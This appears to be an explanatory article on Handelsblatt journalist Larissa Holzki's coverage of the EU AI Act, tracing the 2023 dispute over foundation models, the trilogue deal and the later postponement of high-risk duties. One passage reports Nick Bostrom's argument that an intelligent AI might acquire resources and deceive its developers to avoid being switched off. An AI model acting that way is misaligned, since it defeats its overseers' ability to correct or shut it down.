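# Larissa Holzki's reporting and commentary on the EU AI Act

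## Who Larissa Holzki is and what the AI Act regulates

Larissa Holzki is a German technology journalist at Handelsblatt, a business daily based in Düsseldorf. She has reported on artificial intelligence there since before the European Union agreed on the text of the AI Act. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets duties for AI according to risk and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Much of the dispute over it concerned foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can use to build many different applications. People disagreed about whether the law should bind the companies that make these models, and whether doing so would help or harm European companies.

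Many journalists covered that quarrel, but Holzki's position was unusual because many of the people who wanted the law changed belonged to her newspaper's natural audience. In a brochure for advertisers, Handelsblatt (2024) put its print and e-paper readership at 547,000, described 62 percent of its audience as managerial staff and reported that 72 percent planned to invest in future technologies. Publishers choose flattering figures to sell advertising, so these should be treated with some caution. There is better evidence from the summer of 2023, when more than a hundred European executives and founders signed an open letter against the draft law, including the chief executives of Deutsche Telekom, Siemens Energy and Covestro. Handelsblatt had the text exclusively and ran the story in *Aufbruch in eine neue Zeit* (2023), an 80-page issue devoted to AI.

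### Career

Holzki trained at the Cologne School of Journalism, worked for the Munich daily Süddeutsche Zeitung and joined Handelsblatt in 2019. Her early subjects there were start-ups and defence. According to Bits & Pretzels' profile *Larissa Holzki*, written for a founders' festival in Munich, she covered one of the first generations of German "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, and later how AI, drones and robots are changing the arms industry. Her start-up reporting is more relevant to the AI Act, since founders became some of its loudest critics. The Act largely excludes defence because it exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

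Sebastian Matthes, the editor-in-chief, announced the AI team, which Holzki would lead, in a postscript to his editorial in the special issue of 30 June 2023. The team would write across the paper's departments, develop a newsletter and appear in live formats. Handelsblatt later advertised it as the first AI team in any German newsroom, but the publisher is the only source for that claim. In the same editorial, Matthes wrote that the dangers of AI needed attention, but that understanding the opportunities mattered just as much and Germany was doing poorly at it. These were the views of the editor who set up the team, and not necessarily Holzki's.

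The newsletter, Handelsblatt KI-Briefing, appears weekly ("KI" is the German abbreviation for AI). Sources disagree about its size. Chatbot Summit's industry-conference profile, *Larissa Holzki*, gives more than 150,000 subscribers after five months, while the publisher's brochure gives just over 34,000 recipients in February 2024. If the newsletter started in August 2023, as the brochure's timeline seems to indicate, the two figures describe nearly the same moment and cannot both be right unless they count different things. The lower figure is safer to use because a publisher has no reason to understate its reach to advertisers.

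Holzki also co-wrote a book for the publisher Herder, which Goodreads lists as *Inside KI: Wie Künstliche Intelligenz und ihre Pioniere unser Leben und Arbeiten revolutionieren* (roughly, "how artificial intelligence and its pioneers are revolutionising our lives and work"). The title suggests a focus on people and companies more than on law. So does LoveReading's description of *Warum KI keine Ahnung hat und trotzdem alles kann* ("Why AI has no clue and can do everything anyway"), a related audiobook by Holzki and her Handelsblatt colleague Stephan Scheuer. The description promises portraits of leading figures in Silicon Valley and Europe, along with advice on how to react to what they are building. It says society can steer the AI revolution in its own interest only if it knows and understands the technology and its pioneers. It doesn't mention the AI Act, and the idea of steering is compatible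 with both strict regulation and almost none.

Holzki has since left the AI team for a broader job. She is now Editorial Head of TECH, Handelsblatt's technology conference and the platform around it, where she chooses themes, speakers and formats, according to TECH by Handelsblatt's profile *Larissa Holzki*. She also hosts the Friday podcast Handelsblatt Disrupt, according to Podnews' listing *Handelsblatt Disrupt*. Chatbot Summit calls her "one of the most distinguished tech reporters in Germany", and Bits & Pretzels calls her one of the country's best known. These descriptions are promotional, but they do show that the industry wants her at its events.

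### The risk tiers

The AI Act applies across all industries. BGA, the German wholesale and foreign trade federation, tells its members that the law covers companies of any size that provide or use AI systems, and sorts those systems into four tiers.

The Act prohibits practices in the highest risk tier. The usual example is live facial recognition in public places, although the final law allows police to use it in narrow cases, such as searching for a missing person. The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For limited-risk systems, such as customer-service chatbots, the main requirement is that people can tell they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds practically no requirements for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

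Most of the law's requirements concern high-risk systems. Before selling the hiring software, for example, the provider has to set up a risk management system, check the quality of the data behind the software, write technical documentation and put the product through a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. The employer who buys it also has duties, including following the instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee the results. These obligations depend on the software's purpose, so the same statistical technique could sort holiday photos without being subject to any of them.

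AI systems can be hard to sort by purpose. In 2023, Applied AI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI, tried to classify publicly available systems. It rated 18 percent high risk and 42 percent low risk, and found the other 40 percent unclear, Handelsblatt reported. The initiative argued that unclear classification slows investment. It has an interest in light rules, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest, because a company that can't tell which tier its product falls into can't estimate the cost of bringing it to market.

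### Applications and the models beneath them

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, designed the tiers for applications and published its proposal in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A foundation model fits the tiers badly because it has no single purpose. The same language model may write birthday poems and, inside another company's product, rank job applicants.

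One answer is to regulate the hiring tool, not the model. Richard Socher, a German-born AI researcher and founder of the search company You.com, defended that answer in an interview with Thomas Jahn in the same special issue of Handelsblatt. Socher wanted rules for AI that drives a car or operates on a brain tumour, enforced by specialised authorities similar to the American drug regulator. He saw no sense in general limits such as a prescribed number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. He said there should be no authority for AI, just as there is none for computers. His position rests on the view that people do harm by using a tool for something, so the law should regulate the use.

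The opposing argument is that a small company that turns a rented language model into a hiring tool usually cannot inspect the training data and can do little about a prejudice the model picked up there. If only that company has duties, the law makes it responsible for a defect that the model's developer created and only the developer can properly repair. The same defect will also appear in every other product built on the model.

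Another argument concerns the capability of the system itself, whatever its application. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who debated Socher in that interview, held that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources, and might deceive its developers to avoid being switched off. Socher dismissed such scenarios as science fiction. Someone who shares Bostrom's worry will want scrutiny while a laboratory is still developing the model, and will think Socher's drug regulator would act too late. But Bostrom had not signed the petition for a six-month research pause, and he feared that an authority that grew too large might one day make AI research taboo.

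By the spring of 2023 this disagreement had reached the legislators. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, described it in a written statement for the German parliament, *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), ahead of a hearing on 24 May. She reported that proposals for general-purpose AI ranged from leaving it out of the Act completely to giving it a separate status. The final law gave it a separate status, using the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) explains that the duties for such models increase in steps with computing power. The Act therefore has two systems of rules, one based on an application's purpose and one based on the model itself.

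Lawmakers also had a political reason to look beyond applications. In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Ruschemeier and Bareis interpret the making of the Act partly as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms in developing and supplying AI. On that reading, the law had an industrial side from the beginning, so whether it helps European firms is a fair test of it.

### How the text reached the trilogue

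After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, each settle their own version and then have to agree on a common one. The Council settled its version of the AI Act in December 2022. It wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out how.

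Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and it went much further. It placed duties on the providers of foundation models, regardless of how their customers used the models. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their training data, test and document the model, and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models, which produce text or images, would also have to make clear that the output was machine-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. These duties would apply to models and providers of any size.

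Talks between the institutions, which Brussels calls a trilogue, began the same evening. A small team from Parliament, led by the members responsible for the file, meets representatives of the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency, and the Commission attends as drafter and broker. They work from a table that shows the three versions of each article side by side, with an empty column for the compromise. Staff settle the easy passages between meetings and leave the disputed ones to the politicians. Any agreement is provisional until Parliament and the Council both approve it.

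The meetings are closed, so journalists with good sources have an advantage, and lobbyists have a reason to talk to them. The presidency speaks for governments that can change their minds during negotiations, as Germany, France and Italy showed in November 2023 with an informal position document, or non-paper.

### Looking for a reporter's own view

Handelsblatt keeps much of its journalism for subscribers, and the openly readable sources contain far more about Holzki's jobs than about her opinions of the AI Act. A signed commentary is the best evidence of her opinions, because its author argues in her own name. In an interview, the answers are the guest's. The questions show what the interviewer thought needed an answer, but a good interviewer will often press a view she doesn't hold.

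Panels reveal even less about Holzki's own views, because a moderator's task is to get the others to talk. At the DLD AI Summit in Munich in 2023, according to DLD's profile *Larissa Holzki*, she moderated a discussion of AI innovation and regulation between Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, and managers from Google and Mastercard. The choice of guests can be informative over time, and TECH by Handelsblatt lists founders, executives, investors and researchers as the usual guests of her podcast. Holzki evidently spends much of her working life listening to people who build or finance technology, but that doesn't show what she thinks of what they tell her.

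Holzki's views are harder to identify in news reports. Reporters leave out their verdict, but they still choose the facts, the order and the people they quote. Holzki also shares the byline with Christoph Herwartz and Christof Kerkmann on "Aufstand der Unternehmer" ("Revolt of the entrepreneurs"), the story about the open letter in Handelsblatt's special issue, so no single sentence in it can safely be attributed to her.

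The letter's signatories objected mainly to the planned rules for generative AI. They warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and expected innovative companies to move abroad and investors to hold back. They asked for a common framework with the United States. They wanted the law to set only general principles for generative AI, and a body of experts to keep adapting them to the technology.

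The three reporters themselves wrote that the need for rules was undisputed. They recalled that algorithms meant to detect welfare fraud in the Netherlands had discriminated against minorities. They attributed the dangers to how the technology works, because training data can contain human prejudice and it is hard to trace how a system reaches a result. Those who want to impose duties on model makers start from a similar premise, though the reporters did not conclude that such duties were needed.

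Their choice of sources, however, favours the critics, and nobody in the article defends Parliament's text. Besides the letter, they quoted Applied AI and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, the investor who had started the letter with the former Telekom chief René Obermann and the former French minister Cédric O. She predicted "catastrophic" effects on competitiveness. They also quoted Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, who thought every start-up using AI would need its own compliance department. This selection may reflect sympathy with the critics, or it may simply reflect the news itself, which was a letter from critics that the paper had obtained first.

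However, the reporters criticized the signatories for sending the letter late, more than two years after the Commission's draft. They cited Glauner, who said business could have influenced the law much more easily a few months earlier. They thought a change was still possible because the negotiators could agree on new ideas in the final phase.

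## The fight over foundation models in 2023

The Handelsblatt reporters were right that the text could still change late in the negotiations. In November 2023, less than three weeks before the last planned talks, the German, French and Italian governments adopted much of what the open letter had asked for and opposed statutory duties for foundation models. The June story with Herwartz and Kerkmann is the only 2023 report on the Act that openly readable sources credit to Holzki by name. In the following months she appears mainly as a moderator, and Handelsblatt's autumn coverage is visible mostly through others' links and rewrites.

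### Who signed the June letter

Fortune (2023) counted more than 150 signatories, among them the heads of Renault and Siemens and the chief AI scientist of Meta. The list printed under the German text, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), also includes all three founders of Mistral, a Paris start-up that was only weeks old and planned to build language models for European companies. Christian Miele signed as chairman of the German start-up association. He also ran Headline, a fund that had just invested in Mistral, as Handelsblatt reported elsewhere in its special issue. Andreas Liebl, the head of Applied AI, signed too. In the June story, the reporters presented Applied AI's classification study alongside the letter, and a reader unaware of Liebl's signature could easily take the two for independent evidence.

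The signatories wrote that transparency about how developers build models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release were essential points to examine. These overlap a good deal with the duties Parliament had voted for two weeks earlier. The signatories objected to fixing such duties in a statute and enforcing them rigidly while so little was known about the real risks. Their worry was reasonable, given that the Commission's 2021 draft was already out of date. But they didn't explain what their proposed body of experts could do to a company that ignored it.

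Signing also didn't commit anyone to the position the three governments later took. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, signed in June. At a Science Media Center (2023) briefing on 7 December, he said he was very pleased that the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models.

### A panel in Munich

Holzki's panel with Eva Maydell at the DLD AI Summit took place on 7 September 2023, between the letter and the November crisis. According to DLD's *Synergizing AI Innovation*, the two managers on the panel with Maydell were Ewa Duerr, who leads AI product management at Google Cloud, and Peter Robejsek, Mastercard's country manager for Germany.

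The panel therefore included a lawmaker, a company that makes foundation models and a company more likely to buy AI than to sell it, but no European model maker and nobody who spoke for the people that AI systems assess. In a separate talk at the summit, Maydell, the lawmaker, strongly favoured a middle ground between regulation and freedom to innovate, according to DLD's summary. Conference organisers often choose the panels, so Holzki may not have chosen the speakers.

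### The two-tier approach

In the autumn, Spain, which held the Council presidency, sought a version of Parliament's blanket duties that more governments could accept. It proposed grading the duties so that the strict ones would apply only to the most powerful, or "high-impact", models.

Under the strict tier described in Bareis (2023), *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, providers would have had to red-team a model before release, with testers trying to get past its safeguards. After release, outsiders would have audited the model and its data for bias and security problems. On 1 December, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) published its own two-tier proposal, in line with Spain's. Companies in its lower tier would only have had to disclose information, at very little extra cost.

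The two-tier approach seems designed to help small European companies, since it would have left most of the burden to firms such as OpenAI and Google. But on 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, several European governments opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Eight days later, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach. MEDEF's president had already signed the June letter.

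The Decoder reported that the governments took this position because they feared that rules binding only the large, mostly American providers would reduce trust in the smaller European ones and drive away their customers. A bank choosing between a model that had passed tests required by the EU and one that was exempt might well pick the first. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the tests are too expensive, because an exempt company could take them voluntarily if its customers valued them enough. Another, simpler motive may have been that Mistral hoped to become large, and a threshold would have protected it only while it stayed small.

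### The non-paper and mandatory self-regulation

On Saturday 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a short list of points setting out their position. They welcomed the Act and supported rules for specific uses of general-purpose AI systems, but opposed "un-tested norms" for the underlying models. They proposed mandatory self-regulation of these models through codes of conduct, based on principles the G7 countries had been developing in their Hiroshima process.

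The mandatory part was a model card, a data sheet that describes what a model can do and where it fails. Developers would have to publish one for each foundation model. As examples of its contents, the governments listed the number of parameters, the intended use and its limits, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check that developers applied them. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public where this was necessary for transparency.

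The EU would impose no penalties during an initial observation period of unspecified length. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules in that time, others reported it, and the developers still corrected nothing, the EU would analyse the failures and assess the impact of possible remedies. After that, it "could" set up sanctions. A developer that published a useless model card in the first year would therefore have risked little more than embarrassment.

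Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), wrote on 5 December that the proposal amounted to lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions, and asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. He overstates this slightly, because the governance body might have checked the cards and publicity can hurt a company that sells to cautious customers. But the governments made even the checking optional, so his main complaint is valid.

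Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had said on 15 November that leaving foundation models to a future AI council and later implementing acts could unblock the talks, but that he did not want that outcome. After the non-paper, the members handling the file cancelled their Monday meeting. Table.Media reported on 21 November that a qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules on the models no longer looked likely. Such a majority needs governments that represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of that population, but they needed one more country to block a text.

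### What Aleph Alpha and Mistral had at stake

Taylor Wessing and Bareis both attribute the governments' change of position to pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a language-model company in Heidelberg. Funding levels explain why politicians listened. An article on start-ups in Handelsblatt's special issue reported that Mistral had raised 105 million euros in its first funding round, before it had a product. Agile Robots, which the paper called Germany's most valuable AI start-up, had raised only about three times as much in five years. OpenAI had received roughly a hundred times as much as Mistral. For the paper, the data service PitchBook counted 23 AI unicorns in Europe and 142 in the United States.

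President Emmanuel Macron had just announced 500 million euros to support future French AI champions, so his government had an obvious interest in not burdening the most promising one. Berlin had a similar interest, though its coalition seems to have needed time to agree. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the economics ministry, presented the deal with Paris and Rome as an important step for the coalition too. Her website referred readers to Handelsblatt and other papers for the details, without naming the reporters.

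Compliance costs weigh more on small companies. If testing and documenting a model cost two million euros, that would have been about 2 percent of Mistral's first funding round and about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's funding. This is a reason to exempt small providers, as the two-tier approach would largely have done, but not to free OpenAI from all duties.

Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, did not sign the June letter, but he had already made his case in his written statement for the Bundestag hearing of 24 May. He called the costs of one proposed duty unforeseeable and warned that they would make it risky to use even open-source foundation models. He raised similar objections to the technical documentation and to the summary of copyrighted training data. Parliament's draft also required an adequate level of predictability and interpretability throughout a model's life cycle. He had a strong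 point here, since no laboratory in 2023 could explain in any detail why a large language model gave a particular answer. A regulator might have read "adequate" leniently, but a small company can't plan on that.

By November he went further, saying the Act could prove "existential" for Aleph Alpha, according to Eulerpool's *Critical Two Weeks*, an unsigned English text on a financial-data site. The text appears to rework a Handelsblatt report from about 22 November, because it opens with remarks made at the paper's AI summit and puts the planned agreement 14 days away. Without a byline, it can't be attributed to Holzki, and the quotation is probably a translation.

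Later events neither confirm nor refute the warning. On 12 December Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the political compromise and said that late changes would probably prevent overregulation in some areas. Andrulis later called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse" (MLex, *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*). He may have been right about a draft that never became law, but he also had good reason to exaggerate while negotiators were still writing the text.

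### Handelsblatt's summit and the company letter

Handelsblatt had advertised the summit for 22 November in Munich, and a matching event listing on Qwoted names Holzki as one of the moderators. The speakers included Porsche's IT head Mattias Ulbrich, a Siemens manager, and Feiyu Xu, who had left SAP to help found nyonic, another European developer of foundation models. SAP was the premium partner.

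SAP, a sponsor of the conference, was also lobbying the government. According to Eulerpool, the company wrote jointly with Siemens and the SPD's business forum, an association close to the chancellor's party, to warn the Chancellery and the ministries for economics and digital affairs against overregulation. SAP was building an assistant that uses Microsoft's technology to write job descriptions, and it wanted access to models from several providers. It presumably feared that strict duties would leave it with fewer models to choose from. Newspapers commonly finance conferences through sponsors, and nothing suggests that SAP influenced the coverage.

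The Eulerpool text gives both sides some space. It explains the two-tier approach and mentions Parliament's demand. It also lists proposals by the University of Amsterdam and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. They wanted a compulsory assessment of a system's effects on human rights, and guaranteed access to data for researchers and civil society. But it quotes only Ulbrich and Andrulis directly, and doesn't name the experts who warn of dangers. It explains in some detail why companies thought models harmless, but includes almost nothing about why anyone disagreed. If the Handelsblatt original had the same balance, it leaned towards the companies much as the June story did.

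### Is the risk only in the application?

The companies, like Richard Socher in Handelsblatt's special issue, wanted the law to regulate uses rather than models. There is a practical case for this, because a rule for a hospital's diagnostic tool can specify the harm it is meant to prevent, while a rule for the model has to cover every conceivable use and so tends to become as vague as the requirements Andrulis complained about. According to Eulerpool, Aleph Alpha also argued that developers can build safety filters only into the application.

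That last claim is too strong, because OpenAI had trained the models behind ChatGPT to refuse many requests before other companies built products on them. Filters are also the wrong remedy for some flaws. A filter can catch an insult, but it won't detect that a hiring tool ranks women slightly below equally qualified men, because no single ranking looks wrong.

Bareis made the familiar reply that a model's flaws spread into the applications built on it. He also argued that if only the applications have duties, the costs move from a few model companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller firms. Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to place every burden on application developers. It pointed out that model providers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts, so a small customer can't simply demand the missing information.

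Two German business associations shared this worry. On 4 October, the BVMW, which represents small and medium-sized companies, and the BVDW, which represents the digital economy, asked the negotiators not to push responsibility one-sidedly onto companies further down the chain, warning that this would overwhelm many of them (Berlinboxx, *Einigung im AI-Act*, 2023). Industry therefore did not have a single position in 2023, because companies that build on other people's models had good reasons to want duties for the suppliers.

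If, for example, the model underlying SAP's assistant has learned to describe engineering jobs in language that puts women off, SAP can test for this by generating thousands of advertisements and comparing them, but it can't repair the model. SAP can probably afford the tests, but a company with twenty employees probably can't, and a hundred such companies using the same model would all have to look for the same flaw.

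The reply doesn't fully support Bareis's conclusion that foundation models are high-risk and need regulation before they enter society. A flaw that matters in a hiring tool may be harmless in a program that writes birthday poems, and a developer can't test for uses it doesn't know about. The argument justifies requiring developers to test their models, fix what they can and tell customers what they found, but not treating every model as dangerous.

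Germany, France and Italy partly accepted this. They wrote that the inherent risks lie in applications rather than in the technology, yet they wanted model cards to report studies of bias and red-teaming. Neither would make much sense if a model's flaws arose only in use. By late November the two sides were mainly arguing about whether to penalize developers that failed to do this work.

### The last weeks before the deal

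Bareis blamed the governments' turn partly on the lobbying power of technology companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they spent more than 97 million euros a year lobbying the EU institutions, a 2021 figure that mostly concerns American firms. He grouped Aleph Alpha and Mistral with these companies as owners of the necessary infrastructure, but the influence of a start-up with a hundredth of OpenAI's money came from being one of the few European candidates that Paris and Berlin had.

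More appeals arrived as the deadline approached. On 23 November DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement by digital industry associations, said that only 8 percent of European companies used AI. The same day Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German digital association Bitkom and another signatory of the June letter, called for putting thoroughness before speed. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) he wrote that the EU's data protection law still caused legal uncertainty after five years. On 28 November AI experts warned the German government in a letter that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure", as Bareis reported.

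By then the Commission had offered a compromise between the duties Parliament wanted and the non-paper. The German AI Association (2023) discussed this compromise on 30 November. When the EU ambassadors met in early December, France still insisted on regulated self-regulation. Table.Media reported that other countries were somewhat more flexible, and the Spanish presidency was confident that it could get all three governments to support the Council's mandate again before the trilogue on 6 December.

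## After the deal: does the law help or harm European innovation?

Holzki does not say in any openly available text or recording whether the AI Act helps or harms European companies. She may well have published an answer behind Handelsblatt's paywall, since she led the paper's AI team when the negotiations ended.

Her book with Stephan Scheuer, *Inside KI*, came out in 2024, the year the Act entered into force. A library record lists it under artificial intelligence and futures studies, but those headings give little indication of whether it discusses the law. Her podcast had reached 370 episodes by 2026. The latest four episodes listed in a podcast directory cover world models, drones at the front in Ukraine, robots and the blocked Strait of Hormuz.

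Her later conference panels were also about topics other than the AI Act. In September 2025 she discussed AI and creativity with Anders Warming of BMW and the artist Harry Yeff, according to DLD's speaker page. In January 2026 she joined managers from Infineon, OpenAI and Merantix Momentum on a panel about getting business results from AI. According to the organisers, the panel's message was that companies need to break down silos and move from isolated pilot projects to company-wide use. That explanation of slow progress doesn't involve the law, but it is the panel's and not necessarily hers.

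GTAI's *Artifical Intelligence*, a news page by Germany's foreign trade and investment agency, cites a Handelsblatt report on a planned Franco-German alliance to advance AI in Europe. The page doesn't name the report's author, so the report can't be attributed to Holzki.

### What the negotiators agreed

The negotiators reached their compromise on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. They rejected the non-paper's plan to leave foundation models to codes of conduct and settled on something close to the two-tier approach Spain had proposed.

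The final text is the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Every provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Those that release a model under a free licence and make its parameters public don't have to supply the documentation or the customer information unless the model poses a systemic risk.

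Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through products built on them. Providers of such models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and then assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the group. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do.

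Aleph Alpha's Luminous shows how high the threshold was. Engineers estimate training compute as about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when training works out how to correct it. The largest Luminous model on sale in 2023 had about 70 billion parameters. To reach the threshold, Aleph Alpha would have had to train it on

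10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 2.4 × 10^13 tokens,

or 24 trillion. For comparison, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, a model of the same size from the same year, on 2 trillion tokens. That comes to 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. Luminous was almost certainly well below it too.

The company whose founder had called the Act a possible threat to its existence ended up in the lower tier. The final Act also dropped Parliament's demand for interpretable models, to which Andrulis had objected with good reason. It kept the requirements for documentation and a summary of training data, which he had also criticised. But a small company can at least work out what those will cost.

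### First verdicts

Bitkom (2023) condemned the deal within hours. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called it a "Schaufenster-Erfolg", a shop-window success, at the expense of business and society. He said the rules for generative AI in particular went too far and that the EU was tying a regulatory ball and chain to its companies.

A day later, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) took the opposite view in *EU AI Act* (2023), welcoming the deal as an important step towards legal certainty and a uniform framework. Neither organisation could have studied the finished text, because it didn't exist yet. Aleph Alpha pointed this out on 12 December and declined to give a final assessment.

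Aleph Alpha said the Act contained many undefined legal terms and feared that smaller providers would suffer most from the resulting uncertainty. It welcomed rules that could adapt to new technology, but noted that keeping up with them would take more staff and technical work. The critics of June 2023 had not addressed this trade-off when they asked for flexible principles. Fixed rules go out of date, but companies have to review flexible ones every year, and large companies can more easily pay people to do that.

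Andrulis remained critical. In January 2024 he said the Act risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). He also wanted policymakers to support smaller companies against large technology firms. He later told MLex that the Act was "not horrible", but warned about compliance costs.

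Andrulis's verdict sounds much milder than Bitkom's, but the two are compatible. Andrulis was comparing the law with earlier drafts, which he thought "much worse", while Rohleder seems to have been comparing it with a law that regulated only the technology's uses. Much of the disagreement over whether the Act harms innovation is of this kind, between people who may agree about every paragraph of the law but compare it with different alternatives.

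### Adoption and the code of practice

Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes fears that Germany, France and Italy might still stop the deal. Those fears lasted some weeks, until the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament adopted the Act in March and the Council in May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

The AI Act's entry into force changed little at first, because its duties start in stages. Those for GPAI models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. The three governments had wanted codes of conduct and an initial period without penalties. They got both in a weak sense, but the duties were binding from the start and the law set the date when fines could start.

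The Commission also published the code in July 2025, as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. It explains how a provider can fulfil the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. Aleph Alpha signed part of the code that month. The safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to models with systemic risk, so a company below the systemic-risk threshold had little reason to adopt all of it.

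Aleph Alpha had by then changed its demands. *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024), an entry first made in June 2024 in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbying, records that the company wanted the Act applied with little bureaucracy and in the same way in every member state, with clarity about which authorities would supervise the market. A company that expected the law to destroy it would probably have asked for more, although lobbyists tend to drop demands they can no longer win.

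### The postponement

The next dispute was over high-risk systems. Under the original timetable, the duties for systems such as hiring software would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, a year later. The easiest way to comply is to follow technical standards, but the European standards bodies were late writing them. A company would have had to prove that its software met the Act's requirements before anyone had settled how to measure compliance.

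At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the German government joined France in asking for a twelve-month delay, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI the following day. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May 2026. The EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk duties were due. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring software and the other sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

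German industry had largely supported the change. In its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine digitale Omnibus-Verordnung über KI*, from March 2026, the BVDW welcomed the proposal's clarifications and simplifications as necessary. It also welcomed the Commission's decision to keep the AI rules separate from its reforms of data protection law. In 2023 the BVDW had asked the negotiators to spare companies that build on other people's models. Its support for the Omnibus was consistent with that request, since the Omnibus relieved those companies and left the starting dates for model makers unchanged. The duties on model makers that Berlin and Paris had fought in 2023 therefore took effect before the rules for applications, which both governments had supported in principle.

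Some critics of the Act wanted more than a delay. They proposed a "sector exit", which would take AI in products such as machines out of the Act, arguing that product law already covers it. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) checked this claim against twelve EU product laws. Eleven contained no AI-specific requirements, and the twelfth, on machinery, covered only some aspects. TÜV AI.Lab concluded that an exit would in practice deregulate high-risk AI without simplifying anything. The lab belongs to Germany's technical inspection companies, which earn money by testing products and would presumably test these, but anyone can check its finding by reading the twelve laws. The final Omnibus sets a date for AI in regulated products, so it cannot have removed all of them from the Act.

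A delay helps a company that isn't ready but not one that has already hired staff and paid for documentation, and both learn that waiting can be worthwhile. A year earlier, Csernatoni (2025) had warned in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of rules. Aleph Alpha's complaint about legal uncertainty also applies here, since a founder who planned for August 2026 had to follow the negotiations until late July to learn whether the date still held.

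### What the evidence can show

The Act's most demanding rules for applications, the high-risk duties, have been postponed. As of December 2026 no company has to fulfil them, so nobody can measure their effects yet. The duties for models have applied for sixteen months, and the Commission has had the power to fine model providers for four. Any damage the Act has already done to European innovation must therefore come mostly from companies and investors changing their plans in anticipation. Such changes can be costly, but their effects are hard to separate from everything else that affected AI investment in those years.

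*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025) is the most detailed German-led research on how companies experience the law. Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had signed the June letter, wrote it with the lawyer Robert Kilian and Jana Costas, who was responsible for the empirical part. They interviewed 15 people and held a workshop with 15 stakeholders. They found the interviewees "broadly positive" about the Act, which is evidence against the idea that business simply rejects it.

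The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published the full study, *Simplifying European AI Regulation*. It covers problems a company would notice early, such as complex and late technical standards and uncertainty over who is responsible after someone fine-tunes another firm's model. It also discusses postponing the high-risk duties and giving small companies more support. Kilian has a stake in these questions, having spoken for the German AI Association at a Bundestag hearing in March 2026 (Kilian 2026, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*). That makes the interviewees' approval of the Act somewhat more persuasive, because an industry representative had little reason to play up praise for regulation.

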